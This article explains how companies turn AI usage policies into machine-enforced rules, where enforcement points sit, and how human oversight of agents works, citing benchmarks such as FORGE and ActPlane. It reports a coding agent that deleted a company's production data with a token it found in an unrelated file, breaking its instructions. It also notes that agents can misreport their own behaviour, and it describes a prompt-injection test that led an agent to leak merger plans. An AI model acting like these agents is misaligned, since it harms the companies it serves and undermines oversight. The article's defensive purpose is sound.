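# Enforcing AI usage policies in real time, and making human oversight of AI meaningful in companies

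## AI usage policies, AI agents and the problem of speed

An AI usage policy is an organisation's rules on which AI systems its people may use, with what data, and what those systems may do. Many companies call it an AI acceptable use policy. *What is an AI acceptable use policy (AUP)?*, a guide from the security vendor Tenable, lists the usual parts: who the policy covers, how staff must handle data, which tools they may use, and how the company vets new tools.

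AI usage rules tend to be short. Zywave's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy Sample* (2026), a template for companies to adapt, allows employees to use only approved tools and enter only public, non-sensitive information, and requires them to check the output before using it. The law firm Proskauer's template, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Driven Tools in the Workplace Policy*, covers contractors and outside vendors as well as employees.

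An imaginary company might include these three rules in its policy:

1. **The customer-data rule.** No one may put customer data into an AI tool that the company has not approved.
2. **The deletion rule.** No person or AI agent may delete production data without approval. (Production data means the live records a business runs on, as opposed to test copies.)
3. **The publishing rule.** No person or AI agent may publish internal files outside the company.

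An AI usage policy governs two different things. The first is how staff use AI tools. For example, a salesperson breaks the customer-data rule by pasting a client list into a free chatbot to sort it. The salesperson chose the tool, the data and the timing, so training might have prevented the breach, and a manager can discuss it with them afterwards.

The other is AI agents acting in company systems. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, without a person directing each one. For example, an employee might ask an agent to repair a broken test system, and the agent decides how to do it. If it deletes live data in the process, it breaks the deletion rule even though no employee asked for a deletion. A policy that addresses only what staff type into chatbots does not cover that case.

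### What one tool call looks like

An agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. To affect anything else, the agent makes a tool call, which is a single request to do something outside the model, such as run a command, send a message or change a record. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent proposes an action based on its earlier actions and their results, the action runs, the outcome goes back to the model, and the agent proposes the next action.

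The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to other software. In the format set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), a request to delete a company's bookings might look like this, with an invented tool and an invented storage volume (roughly, a disk in the cloud):

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_volume",
    "arguments": { "volume_id": "customer-bookings-live" }
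  }
}
```

The receiving software finds the tool by name, runs it with those arguments, and returns a result and an indication of whether an error occurred. The message doesn't include the agent's reason for the deletion or any record of whether someone asked for it. The protocol allows the model to choose on its own which tool to call and when. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call, and each application's developers decide how to present calls to the user.

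A real call of this kind ran in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent (the product Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6) hit a mismatch in login credentials during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Then it sent one request to the cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

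### Why a document or a log comes too late

PocketOS's written standing instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, though the wording quoted in Crane's account mentions only commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the principles it had broken. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, so the agent's reply is poor evidence of why it acted as it did. But the reply quotes the rule, so the rule was available to the model. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

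Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company's system honoured the request because it carried a valid token, as it would have for any other program. No component between the agent and the database contained the deletion rule, so the rule had no effect. Crane wrote after a Saturday when rental firms had no records of the customers at their counters, and before Railway recovered the data. Railway now holds deletions of this type for 48 hours before they become final.

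Reading the logs afterwards has a simpler defect. By the time a completed deletion appears in a log, the data has gone.

Later review can still be valuable when it happens before any harm is done. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied developers who use software agents. Participants discussed checking the agent's finished output more than any other form of oversight, and they seldom watched action logs live. This is often reasonable for code, because a faulty change doesn't harm customers while it waits for review. But outsiders can copy an internal file from a public website before anyone opens the log. Speed is also a problem for the rules on staff, because the client list that the salesperson pasted into a chatbot left the company as soon as they pressed enter.

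Agents' logs are also hard to review. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that these logs are large, often repetitive and loosely structured, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them.

### How much one reviewer can follow

Some arithmetic gives a feel for the size of the gap. Suppose an agent takes a step every 3.75 seconds and a careful review of one step takes a minute. Both figures are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The share of steps that one reviewer can follow is the time per step divided by the time per review:

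3.75 seconds ÷ 60 seconds = 1/16

A reviewer who spends a minute on each step can check about one in sixteen of the steps a single agent takes. In an eight-hour day the agent takes 7,680 steps, and reviewing them all would take 128 hours, or sixteen working days. If exactly one step in a long run is dangerous and the reviewer picks steps at random, the chance of picking that one is about 6%, and it may already have run by then. With ten agents, the share of steps reviewed drops to one in 160. To keep up with even one agent, the reviewer could spend only 3.75 seconds on each step, which is long enough to read a short sentence but not to find out which database a volume belongs to.

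Agents whose speed has been measured were slower than the one in the example. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that three models from the open Qwen family took between 6.0 and 7.2 steps a minute, and Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer. Most of the time went on running code rather than generating the model's output. At the Qwen models' pace, a reviewer who needs a minute per step can follow one step in six or seven.

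The one-minute figure is harder to check. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a single reviewer screened 1,131 records of research papers at an average of 1.04 minutes each, but that is a different kind of work. Judging a tool call might take less time, or much more if the danger lies in something the agent did ten steps earlier.

The argument from speed has limits. Many agents don't run for long without a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before someone intervened. Also, not every step needs careful review, since an agent that reads one file after another usually harms nobody.

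An agent can also pause for approval, so that the reviewer misses nothing, but this slows the work. Ten steps at 3.75 seconds each take 37.5 seconds. With a one-minute approval before each step, the same task takes more than ten and a half minutes, seventeen times as long, and occupies a reviewer for nearly all of that time. A company that required approval for everything would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

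### In, on and over the loop

In the usual terms for a person's role in overseeing an agent, "the loop" is the agent's cycle of proposing and acting. Writers use terms such as "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, apply it to anyone who actively takes part in a system's operation, including people who label its data. The narrower definitions below distinguish three positions by what a person can see and what they can stop.

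A human *in* the loop approves each action before it runs. This is the firmest stop of the three positions because it is the only one in which nothing happens until a person agrees. But that person sees only the requests sent to them, in whatever detail the screen provides. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the PocketOS agent did not use the dashboard, so a confirmation box there would not have appeared either. People who approve many requests may also stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue.

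A human *on* the loop watches the agent work and can intervene, but the agent's actions run by default. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, treats this role as different in kind from being *in* the loop. On this account, the process cannot produce its output without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. Someone who must approve every output and does so out of routine would therefore provide no oversight.

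The person on the loop can follow an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than single requests. At PocketOS, an alert watcher might have noticed the agent searching unrelated files for a token and stopped it. Once the agent had sent the request, the watcher would have had at most nine seconds to react and no obvious way to recall it. Watching can prevent an agent's next action, but it is a weak defence against a single action that does all its damage at once.

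A human *over* the loop sets the rules and reviews overall results. This person can see patterns that someone checking individual actions would miss, such as how often agents attempt deletions or which tokens grant more access than their purpose requires. The token at PocketOS was meant for managing web domains but could also delete databases, and a person over the loop could have found and changed that months earlier. This person cannot stop an individual action in progress and will probably hear about it afterwards. Their rules can prevent a whole class of actions, but only if some mechanism applies those rules while the agent is running.

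One person can hold more than one of these positions, and a company can put its agents under different ones for different actions. People disagree about how far to rely on each. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, reports from the RSAC security conference that Vodafone's security chief wants people on the loop, because having them control or review everything will not scale. Google Cloud's chief operating officer told the same conference that intruders now move from their first foothold to other systems in under 30 seconds, down from more than ten minutes. That is half the time one careful review takes. But this argument concerns defending against attackers, who benefit from every second of delay. It applies poorly to a company's own agent tidying up a database, where a pause usually does little harm.

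The same split appeared at the Black Hat security conference in August. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported arguments against relying on approvals when enterprises will soon run thousands of agents, while IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reported security leaders calling for human oversight of high-risk actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, but not every step, so the two camps are closer than the headlines suggest.

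Any company that runs agents must therefore answer two questions. How can it enforce its rules as fast as its agents act? And once automatic checks handle most of those actions, what can people still do that affects the outcome?

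## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can apply

A company can enforce a rule as fast as its agents act only if software can apply the rule without a person interpreting it each time. Policy as code is the practice of writing rules that software can apply in this way. The simplest kind is a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer for the same input and doesn't rely on an AI model's judgment. The decision point is the component that evaluates the rules to determine whether the policy allows an action.

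To implement the imaginary company's seemingly simple deletion rule, a programmer would need to know which commands count as deleting, how the software can tell production data from test data, whose approval counts, and how long that approval lasts. Answering these questions is most of the work of translating the rule into code.

### Listing the actions and the facts

The first step is to list the actions the rule governs, because the rule has no effect on any action missing from the list. For the deletion rule, the list includes every tool call that can destroy live data, even if its name doesn't contain "delete". For example, an agent can wipe out a database by restoring an old backup over it.

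Next come the facts that the decision point needs. For an agent's request to delete the volume `customer-bookings-live`, they might look like this:

| Fact | Value for this request | Where the software finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A coding agent working for an engineer | The agent's login |
| Which tool | `delete_volume` | The tool call |
| Which data | A production volume | The volume's name is in the call, but its status is in the company's inventory |
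| Which destination | None, since nothing leaves the company | The tool call |
| What happened earlier | Nobody has approved this deletion | A log of approvals |

The tool call doesn't contain the two most important facts, the volume's status and the missing approval. Both must come from records the agent cannot edit. Otherwise, the agent could mistakenly report that it is working in a test environment.

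Written rules often leave out details that a machine needs to check them. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. A computer could in principle check 1,127 of them by looking at files, commands and network connections, but only 26.4% of those spelled out every command and path needed for the check. A typical example is "Run the full test suite before committing", which omits the command that runs the tests, so someone has to supply it. Company usage policies cover more ground in fewer words, so they probably leave out more.

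In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) convert policy documents into records with separate fields for a rule's scope, conditions, exceptions and required evidence. This format is useful even to someone working by hand, because an empty field shows what the policy doesn't specify.

### One rule written three ways

In plain English, the deletion rule is:

> No person or AI agent may delete production data without approval.

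As a condition over named facts, it might become:

```
For the action delete_volume:
  allow if  the volume's environment is "test"
        or  the approvals log lists this volume
  otherwise do not run it
```

And in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_volume",
  resource
)
when {
  resource.environment == "test" ||
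  context.approved_volumes.contains(resource)
};
```

`principal` is whoever makes the request, and leaving it unrestricted makes the rule cover people as well as agents. `resource` is the volume, `context` holds facts that the surrounding software supplies with the request, and `||` means "or". *RAISE* (2026), a paper on getting language models to write Cedar, explains that Cedar denies a request unless at least one `permit` rule applies. An unlabelled volume therefore stays where it is.

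The Cedar version is slightly broader than the English policy. It protects all data except test data, rather than only production data, so it also covers a demonstration copy whose loss wouldn't matter. Erring in this direction is sensible, but the policy's owner should know about the change and agree to it.

### Allow, ask or deny

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny". Tools for supervising agents commonly add a third outcome, "ask", which holds the action until a person decides. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that returns one of these three outcomes for each action an agent proposes on a developer's own computer. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for systems with many agents, also has a "modify" outcome. For the deletion rule, the software around Cedar could show a permission prompt when Cedar denies an action for lack of approval.

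Someone also has to choose what happens when the check breaks. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) blocks the agent's actions if the policy software hits an error. The system in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) lets the action run, so that a bug in a check doesn't stop legitimate work. Blocking is the better default for deleting live data, since a delay usually does less harm than a lost database.

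### Testing the rule and keeping track of versions

A rule can be valid code and still do something its author didn't intend. Aravind tested AgentWall on 14 cases, writing down the expected outcome of each. Six of them show the range:

| Proposed action | Intended outcome | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project folder | Allow | Allow |
| Read a private login key | Deny | Deny |
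| Install software with administrator rights | Ask | Ask |
| Delete rows from a database table | Ask | Ask |
| Delete a whole database table | Deny | Deny |
| Run `rm -rf /tmp/test` | Ask | **Deny** |

The last command, `rm -rf /tmp/test`, deletes a folder of temporary files, and AgentWall should have asked the user about it. But the policy also contained a rule against `rm -rf /`, which would erase the entire disk, and the software applied that rule to any command starting with those characters, including this one. The other 13 cases came out as intended.

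Aravind calls this a precision problem rather than a safety failure, because AgentWall blocked the command. That's fair for this case, but the same loose matching in an "allow" rule would let dangerous commands through, and 14 cases chosen by the tool's own author are too few to rule that out.

Testers should also look for actions that satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel agreement that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, and proposes using software to search for such cases and show them to the people concerned. The Cedar rule above has a similar gap because its list of approved volumes has no expiry date. A volume approved for deletion in March, when it was empty, could still be deleted in June, when it holds customer bookings.

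Fixing that gap creates a new version of the rule, which needs to be run against the old test cases again. In the AOS design, every decision includes the rule version, the result and a justification, so a reviewer can later work out which wording applied. AgentWall picks up an edited rule mid-session without a restart, which is convenient in an emergency but lets a mistaken edit take effect just as quickly.

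Companies with long policies will want a language model to write the rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that existing approaches usually rely on a model's translation that nobody has validated, so there is no guarantee that the rules are correct. Mondl and colleagues check the model's rules with Cedar's own tools, which look for errors, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect, and with a second model, which compares the rules with the original text.

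Mondl and colleagues tried this on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. An earlier team had coded only 23 of those rules by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, the new rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present the high block rates as evidence of better coverage, but they didn't measure whether agents could still do their jobs. A rule set that stops nearly every change to a patient's record may be useless to a hospital, even if it follows the policy faithfully. They acknowledge that developers switch the protection off when rules are too tight.

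### Why some rules need a record of where data came from

The publishing rule, "No person or AI agent may publish internal files outside the company", is harder to enforce than the deletion rule. An agent could read an internal sales report, write a summary and post it on a public website. The final tool call would contain the summary and a web address, but nothing to show that the text came from an internal file. A search for the file's exact wording would miss a paraphrase.

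The decision point therefore needs a record of what the agent read and which later steps might have drawn on it. Security researchers call this provenance. Cedar keeps no history, so other software would have to build the record and supply it to Cedar as facts. Of the rules that Zheng and colleagues studied, 16% depended on the order of events or the movement of data, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule.

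*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a system that keeps this record by logging every message, tool call and result and linking each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks the log, facts about the action and the identity of whoever is behind it against rules written in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial wins.

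In Datalog of this style, the publishing rule could take three lines:

```
Internal(e) :- FromInternalFile(e).
Internal(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Internal(d).
Deny(a)     :- PublishesOutside(a), Internal(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The first line labels the contents of an internal file as internal. The second applies the same label to anything that depends on something internal, directly or indirectly. The third blocks an action that would publish labelled material outside the company.

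The weakness is that FORGE can overestimate what a message depends on. It cannot detect which parts of the input a model used, so it treats each message from the model as dependent on all of that input. Once an agent has read one internal file, everything it writes later in that conversation counts as internal, even a public notice about opening hours.

Palumbo and colleagues use a narrower rule for email, which blocks a message to an outsider only if the message contains sensitive data and untrusted material has influenced it. The rule targets prompt injection, in which text is planted in something the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In their test, an agent running GPT-4.1 mini read planted text with instructions to email secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a written instruction against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With the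 Datalog rule in place, the agent still tried to send them, but FORGE blocked every attempt.

### What FORGE did to customer service

Palumbo and colleagues ran a much larger test than those five trials of one attack. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and changes records in a database. They translated the benchmark's written airline and online shop policies, each hundreds of lines long, into several dozen Datalog rules apiece. One airline rule blocks a cancellation unless the booking qualifies, for instance because the customer made it within the past 24 hours. Another stops the agent from adding checked bags that the customer hasn't requested.

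Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times with FORGE and four times without it. The agents had the written policy in their instructions in both cases. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The share of airline tasks that a model completed on all four attempts rose from 58.0% to 67.3%.

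The airline gain came from the 33 pairings of a model with an airline task in which FORGE blocked at least one action. Success on those pairings rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117, it was 84.8% with or without FORGE. FORGE explained its refusals, and agents could often use the explanation to correct themselves. Of the 68 airline runs with a blocked action, 52 still ended in success.

Gemini was an exception, falling from 82.5% to 81.0% on the airline tasks. But FORGE blocked Gemini's actions on only two of the 50 tasks, and Gemini did better on those two. The drop came from tasks where FORGE blocked nothing, so it was most likely due to chance.

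With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds at the server and 0.72 milliseconds from the agent's side, which includes the time to send the request. With the checks, the average airline task took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1, partly because agents had to try again after a refusal. The cost of using the models rose by less than 4%.

These results measure task completion more than compliance. Without FORGE, agents in 17 retail runs looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those runs still received full marks. The rules also have gaps. The airline rule on confirmation accepts a "yes" from anywhere in the conversation without tying it to a booking, so a customer's agreement to one change also counts as agreement to the next.

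FORGE was much more disruptive on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Its rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also cut the completion rate for tasks with no attack in them from 83.7% to 62.5%. At that rate, a company would lose about a quarter of the tasks its agents would otherwise complete.

### Why blocking an action can help an agent finish

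Reddy and colleagues offer an explanation, from the same simulated airline, for why an agent achieves more when software refuses some of its requests. The airline's cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not that the policy allows the cancellation. An agent that wrongly cancels a non-refundable ticket therefore gets no error message and may report success, even though the damage to the records may already have made the task impossible to complete. When they ran GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

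Four short checks, written in ordinary code, block cancellations that don't qualify, baggage changes that break the rules, any change to the number of passengers, and changes to a record the agent hasn't read. With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750. The stronger GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% over 250 runs, which were not repeated.

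In one task, a simulated customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one. The customer could mislead the model but not the checks, because they looked up the facts in the booking record.

The failures are just as useful to anyone planning such checks:

- Judged against the benchmark's reference solutions, the cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something. The baggage check was right twice in 42.
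- On one task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.
- Three tasks on which the checks blocked GPT-5.2 went worse than before.
- In a small retail test, success fell from 40 runs in 64 to 37. The shop's tools already refused invalid changes, so the checks had little to add, and a coding mistake made them reject some corrected requests.

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation check. Removing any of the other checks from the set that the team audited raised success. A company that wrote four such rules and looked only at the overall improvement would keep a baggage rule that is wrong 95% of the time.

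The positive results in this study and the FORGE study come mainly from the same 50 airline tasks, so they don't count as two independent confirmations. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with the right features and couldn't find one.

### Words that resist translation

A policy might say that agents may use only the customer data "necessary" for a task and must share it only where "appropriate", but databases don't have fields that record either judgment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that "sensitive" and "harmful" pose the same problem, because their meaning depends on context in a way that formal policy languages cannot express. In the instruction files that Zheng and colleagues studied, 17% of the rules concerned only how an agent reasons, communicates or presents its output, so the system's files and commands don't show whether the agent followed them.

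One remedy is to replace a vague word such as "necessary" with a narrower rule, for example that an agent answering a question about a booking may read only that customer's bookings. Software can enforce this rule deterministically, and staff can predict what it will do. But it will give the wrong result in unusual cases, such as when a couple have booked one trip through two accounts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for attaching legal terms to AI agents, keeps duties such as acting reasonably in ordinary language and lets the parties pair each with a narrower clause for software to enforce. Keeping both is wise because an agent can obey the clause and still breach the duty.

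*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to interpret each tool call and fixed rules to decide whether to allow it, deny it, require approval or escalate it. The model records certain facts about the call by choosing from fixed lists. For example, it might record whether the recipient of a payment came from the user's own request, a planted instruction or an unknown source. Before the rules go live, a program checks every combination of facts for one in which the rules would permit something that a stated safety requirement forbids. This can prove that the rules meet the requirement, but not that the model will choose the right item from each list.

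On AgentDyn, a benchmark of long, changeable tasks, ActGov cut the rate of successful attacks on an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8.6% to 0.7%. The agent's completion rate on tasks without attacks also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues instead applied rules developed on AgentDojo's tasks, the completion rate fell to 10.0%. A company using this method would probably have to extend its rules each time it gave its agents a new kind of work.

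The remaining option is to leave the judgment to a person or to a classifier, a model that decides whether an action breaks the policy. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines a model's judgment with fixed rules. Code checks whatever the stored records can settle, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer really asked to cancel. GPT-4.1 completed 50% of the airline tasks with no checks, 57.1% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. The contribution of the questions is uncertain, because each task was run only once and the gap between 68% and 72% is two tasks out of 50. The contribution of the code is clearer, which suggests using code to check whatever the records can settle before asking a model or a person.

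The same researchers also examined 260 proposed changes to records, 101 of which were wrong. Of those, 42 passed every question, because the questions were based on the policy and the mistake was a failure to match what the customer had asked for. A more exact translation of the policy would not catch an agent that makes a permitted change to the wrong booking. To catch that, a classifier or a person has to compare the action with the request.

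## Placing the checks where AI actions must pass through them

A Cedar rule can return "deny", and a classifier might give an action a risk score of 95 out of 100, but neither result stops the action by itself. The enforcement point is the component that carries out the decision by letting the action through, holding it or blocking it. It has to sit where the action cannot bypass it, but the decision point can run anywhere that lets it answer in time, even on another company's servers.

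A company can therefore judge risk well without stopping risky actions. An article from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern IT, describes companies that score risk and detect anomalies while the work carries on, because nobody has connected an enforcement point to the live system. In its example, an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, and the assistant retrieves documents that the employee isn't cleared to read. If the company's software only logs the problem, the employee still gets the summary.

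AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes software that checks agents' tool calls against Cedar rules. In log-only mode, the software evaluates every request and records the result but blocks nothing. This is a good way to try out a new rule, because the logs show how many real requests it would have blocked. But log-only mode can be set for a single rule or for the whole set of rules, and the setting for the whole set overrides the settings for single rules. If someone leaves the whole set in log-only mode after a trial, every rule can be marked "active" while none of them blocks anything.

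### Six places for an enforcement point

A request from an employee or an agent passes through several pieces of software on its way to the data. The table lists where a company can put an enforcement point, starting at the employee's end. A gateway is a server that handles the traffic between two systems.

| Place | What a check there can inspect | What gets past it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
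| The employee's browser or device | Text and files as staff paste or upload them | Anything on a personal phone or an unmanaged computer | The IT department |
| The gateway to AI models | Prompts and the models' replies | AI tools that connect to their provider directly | The team that runs the company's AI platform |
| The gateway to tools | Each tool call and its arguments | Actions by any other route, including inside a script | The same team, with rules from the security team |
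| The program that runs the agent | The conversation, earlier results and the proposed call | Agents that run in a different program | The program's maker and its administrator, or sometimes the employee |
| The operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made | Changes inside a remote service, and the meaning of a text | Whoever administers the machine |
| The target system's access rights | Every request that reaches the data | Permitted actions for the wrong purpose | The system's owner |

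No single team controls all six. ISACA's article recommends that the security team set the rules, a platform team build the shared checks, and application teams connect their agents to those checks.

### The browser and the gateway to models

A check on the employee's device can stop the salesperson in section one's example before the client list leaves the laptop. Microsoft's Edge for Business browser includes data loss prevention, software that looks for sensitive information leaving a company. Microsoft's instructions for blocking sensitive data from unapproved AI apps apply to Windows devices that the employer manages. They don't cover an agent running on a server, which has no browser window for anyone to paste into.

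A gateway to models covers both staff and agents if their software sends its requests through it. TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, explains how to set this up for the desktop and coding versions of Anthropic's Claude. An administrator enters the gateway's address and a list of permitted tools in settings that employees cannot override. Claude's website has no such setting, so an employer has to govern its use by other means.

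Even when every prompt and reply goes through the gateway, the gateway covers only part of an agent's work. It can refuse a prompt that contains customer data, and it can inspect a reply in which the model proposes deleting a volume. But the agent then sends the deletion command to the database without going back through the gateway.

### The gateway to tools

Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose message format appeared earlier. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools in that format. A company might run one for its bookings database and another for email. The agent's software gets a list of tools from each server, passes it to the model, and sends each of the model's calls to the server that offers the tool. Because the calls share a format, one gateway can check them all, whichever agent sent them.

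AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway of this kind. The rules sit outside the agent's code, so the security team can change them without asking the agent's developers, and the agent cannot edit them.

A gateway works only if the agent has no other way to reach its target. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a gateway in front of the approved tools could have stopped it only if the company had also blocked direct connections from the agent's machine. The same applies to any agent that can run commands, since a command can do almost anything a tool can.

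### The program that runs the agent

The program that runs the agent has the most context, because it holds the conversation and the results of every earlier step. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building company agents, an administrator can connect an outside service as the decision point, which determines whether each tool call may run. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the service receives the user's latest prompt, recent messages, the output of earlier tools, the identities of the user and the agent, and the proposed call and the agent's stated reason for it. If the service rejects the call, Copilot Studio, as the enforcement point, stops the agent and tells the user that it has blocked their message.

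This is enough information to compare the proposed call with what the user asked for. But the conversation may contain customer data, and Microsoft warns that the outside provider may store it in another region and under different terms. Using the provider to enforce a company's customer-data rule could therefore break that rule.

The service also doesn't cover every agent. Copilot Studio calls it only for agents in which a model chooses the steps, and not for its older "classic" agents. An agent built in another product needs its own check.

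### The operating system

An agent can write a script in one step and run it in the next. A check on tool calls would find only a request to run a script, even if the script deletes a folder of customer records. But any program has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so a check there applies no matter how the action came about.

Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane, released in June 2026, to enforce rules in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. ActPlane attaches labels to programs, files and network connections and passes them on as data moves. If a program reads a file of passwords and then tries to contact an outside address, a rule can block the connection. Rules can also depend on the order of actions. One lets an agent save its code to the project's history only if the tests have passed since the last edit. A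 rule can block an action before it happens, shut down the program just after it acts, or send the agent a reminder. Agents can add stricter rules for themselves but cannot loosen the rules they started with.

The team tested ActPlane on 190 recordings of coding agents at work, 114 of which contained a violation. With ActPlane, the agent ended up following the rule in 86 of the 114, compared with 38 to 44 for three alternatives that examined only tool calls. The alternatives did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but caught almost nothing when the forbidden action was hidden inside another file. As with FORGE, explaining the refusal mattered a great deal. Without explanations, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations, but the agent ended up complying in only 27 cases.

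With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added only 1.9% to the time replayed agent work took and 6.5% to the time needed to build the Linux kernel from source code, a much heavier load on the system. Neither test triggered a rule, so the figures leave out the time an agent spends trying again after a refusal.

The bigger drawback is accuracy. ActPlane interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 recordings that broke no rule, nearly always because a model had translated the written rule too broadly. In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, the agent acted unsafely in 106 without ActPlane, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these. It also stepped in on 16% of the tasks the agent had handled safely without it. The tasks in this test were instructions to do something harmful, and a model wrote the rules after reading them, so the test doesn't cover an agent that goes wrong while carrying out an innocent request.

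The 28 unsafe tasks that ActPlane missed included harmful chat messages and changes to a database inside another service. The missed database changes matter for the deletion rule because a deletion at a cloud provider can look the same to the operating system on the agent's machine as any other connection to that provider.

### The customer-data rule in an ordinary office

The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* describes an upload of the kind the customer-data rule forbids. In March 2025, a temporary worker at this Australian state agency uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. It contained personal details of 2,031 people, including some health information. The agency has found no sign that anyone else obtained the data.

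Employees use AI far more than they did at the time of that upload. Verizon's summary of its yearly data breach report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), puts the share of employees who regularly use AI at 45%, up from 15% a year earlier. The summary describes this as use of unapproved tools, but the full report, as quoted by Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026), counts regular users of AI on company devices, "authorized or not". More worrying for this rule, 67% of the people using AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts.

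Suppose the salesperson opens an unapproved chatbot in the company's managed browser and pastes in the client list. The browser can recognise the customer data and block it. This check doesn't work if the salesperson switches to a different browser, so the company has to block the chatbot there too. Microsoft's 2025 documentation describes a setting that blocks unapproved AI apps in browsers without the check.

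A personal account with an approved tool is harder to block, because it uses the same web address as the company's own account. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* explains one solution for Claude. The customer's network adds a line to each request listing the accounts the customer has approved, and Anthropic refuses requests from any others. OpenAI offers something similar for ChatGPT, though in the desktop and phone apps it works only on devices the customer manages and has specially configured. The method doesn't cover a personal phone on a mobile connection, because its requests don't pass through the customer's network.

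Some data reaches personal accounts without any pasting. For example, an employee can connect a personal Claude account to a work mailbox. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a separate setting to prevent this. Browser extensions are another route. According to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026), more than 15% of users at the average company had installed unauthorised AI extensions.

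If the salesperson emails the list home and uses a personal computer, no check on AI tools applies. The remaining defence is to limit downloads from the systems that hold the data, so that an employee cannot get 12,000 rows to paste anywhere. After its breach, the NSW Reconstruction Authority added controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its main systems.

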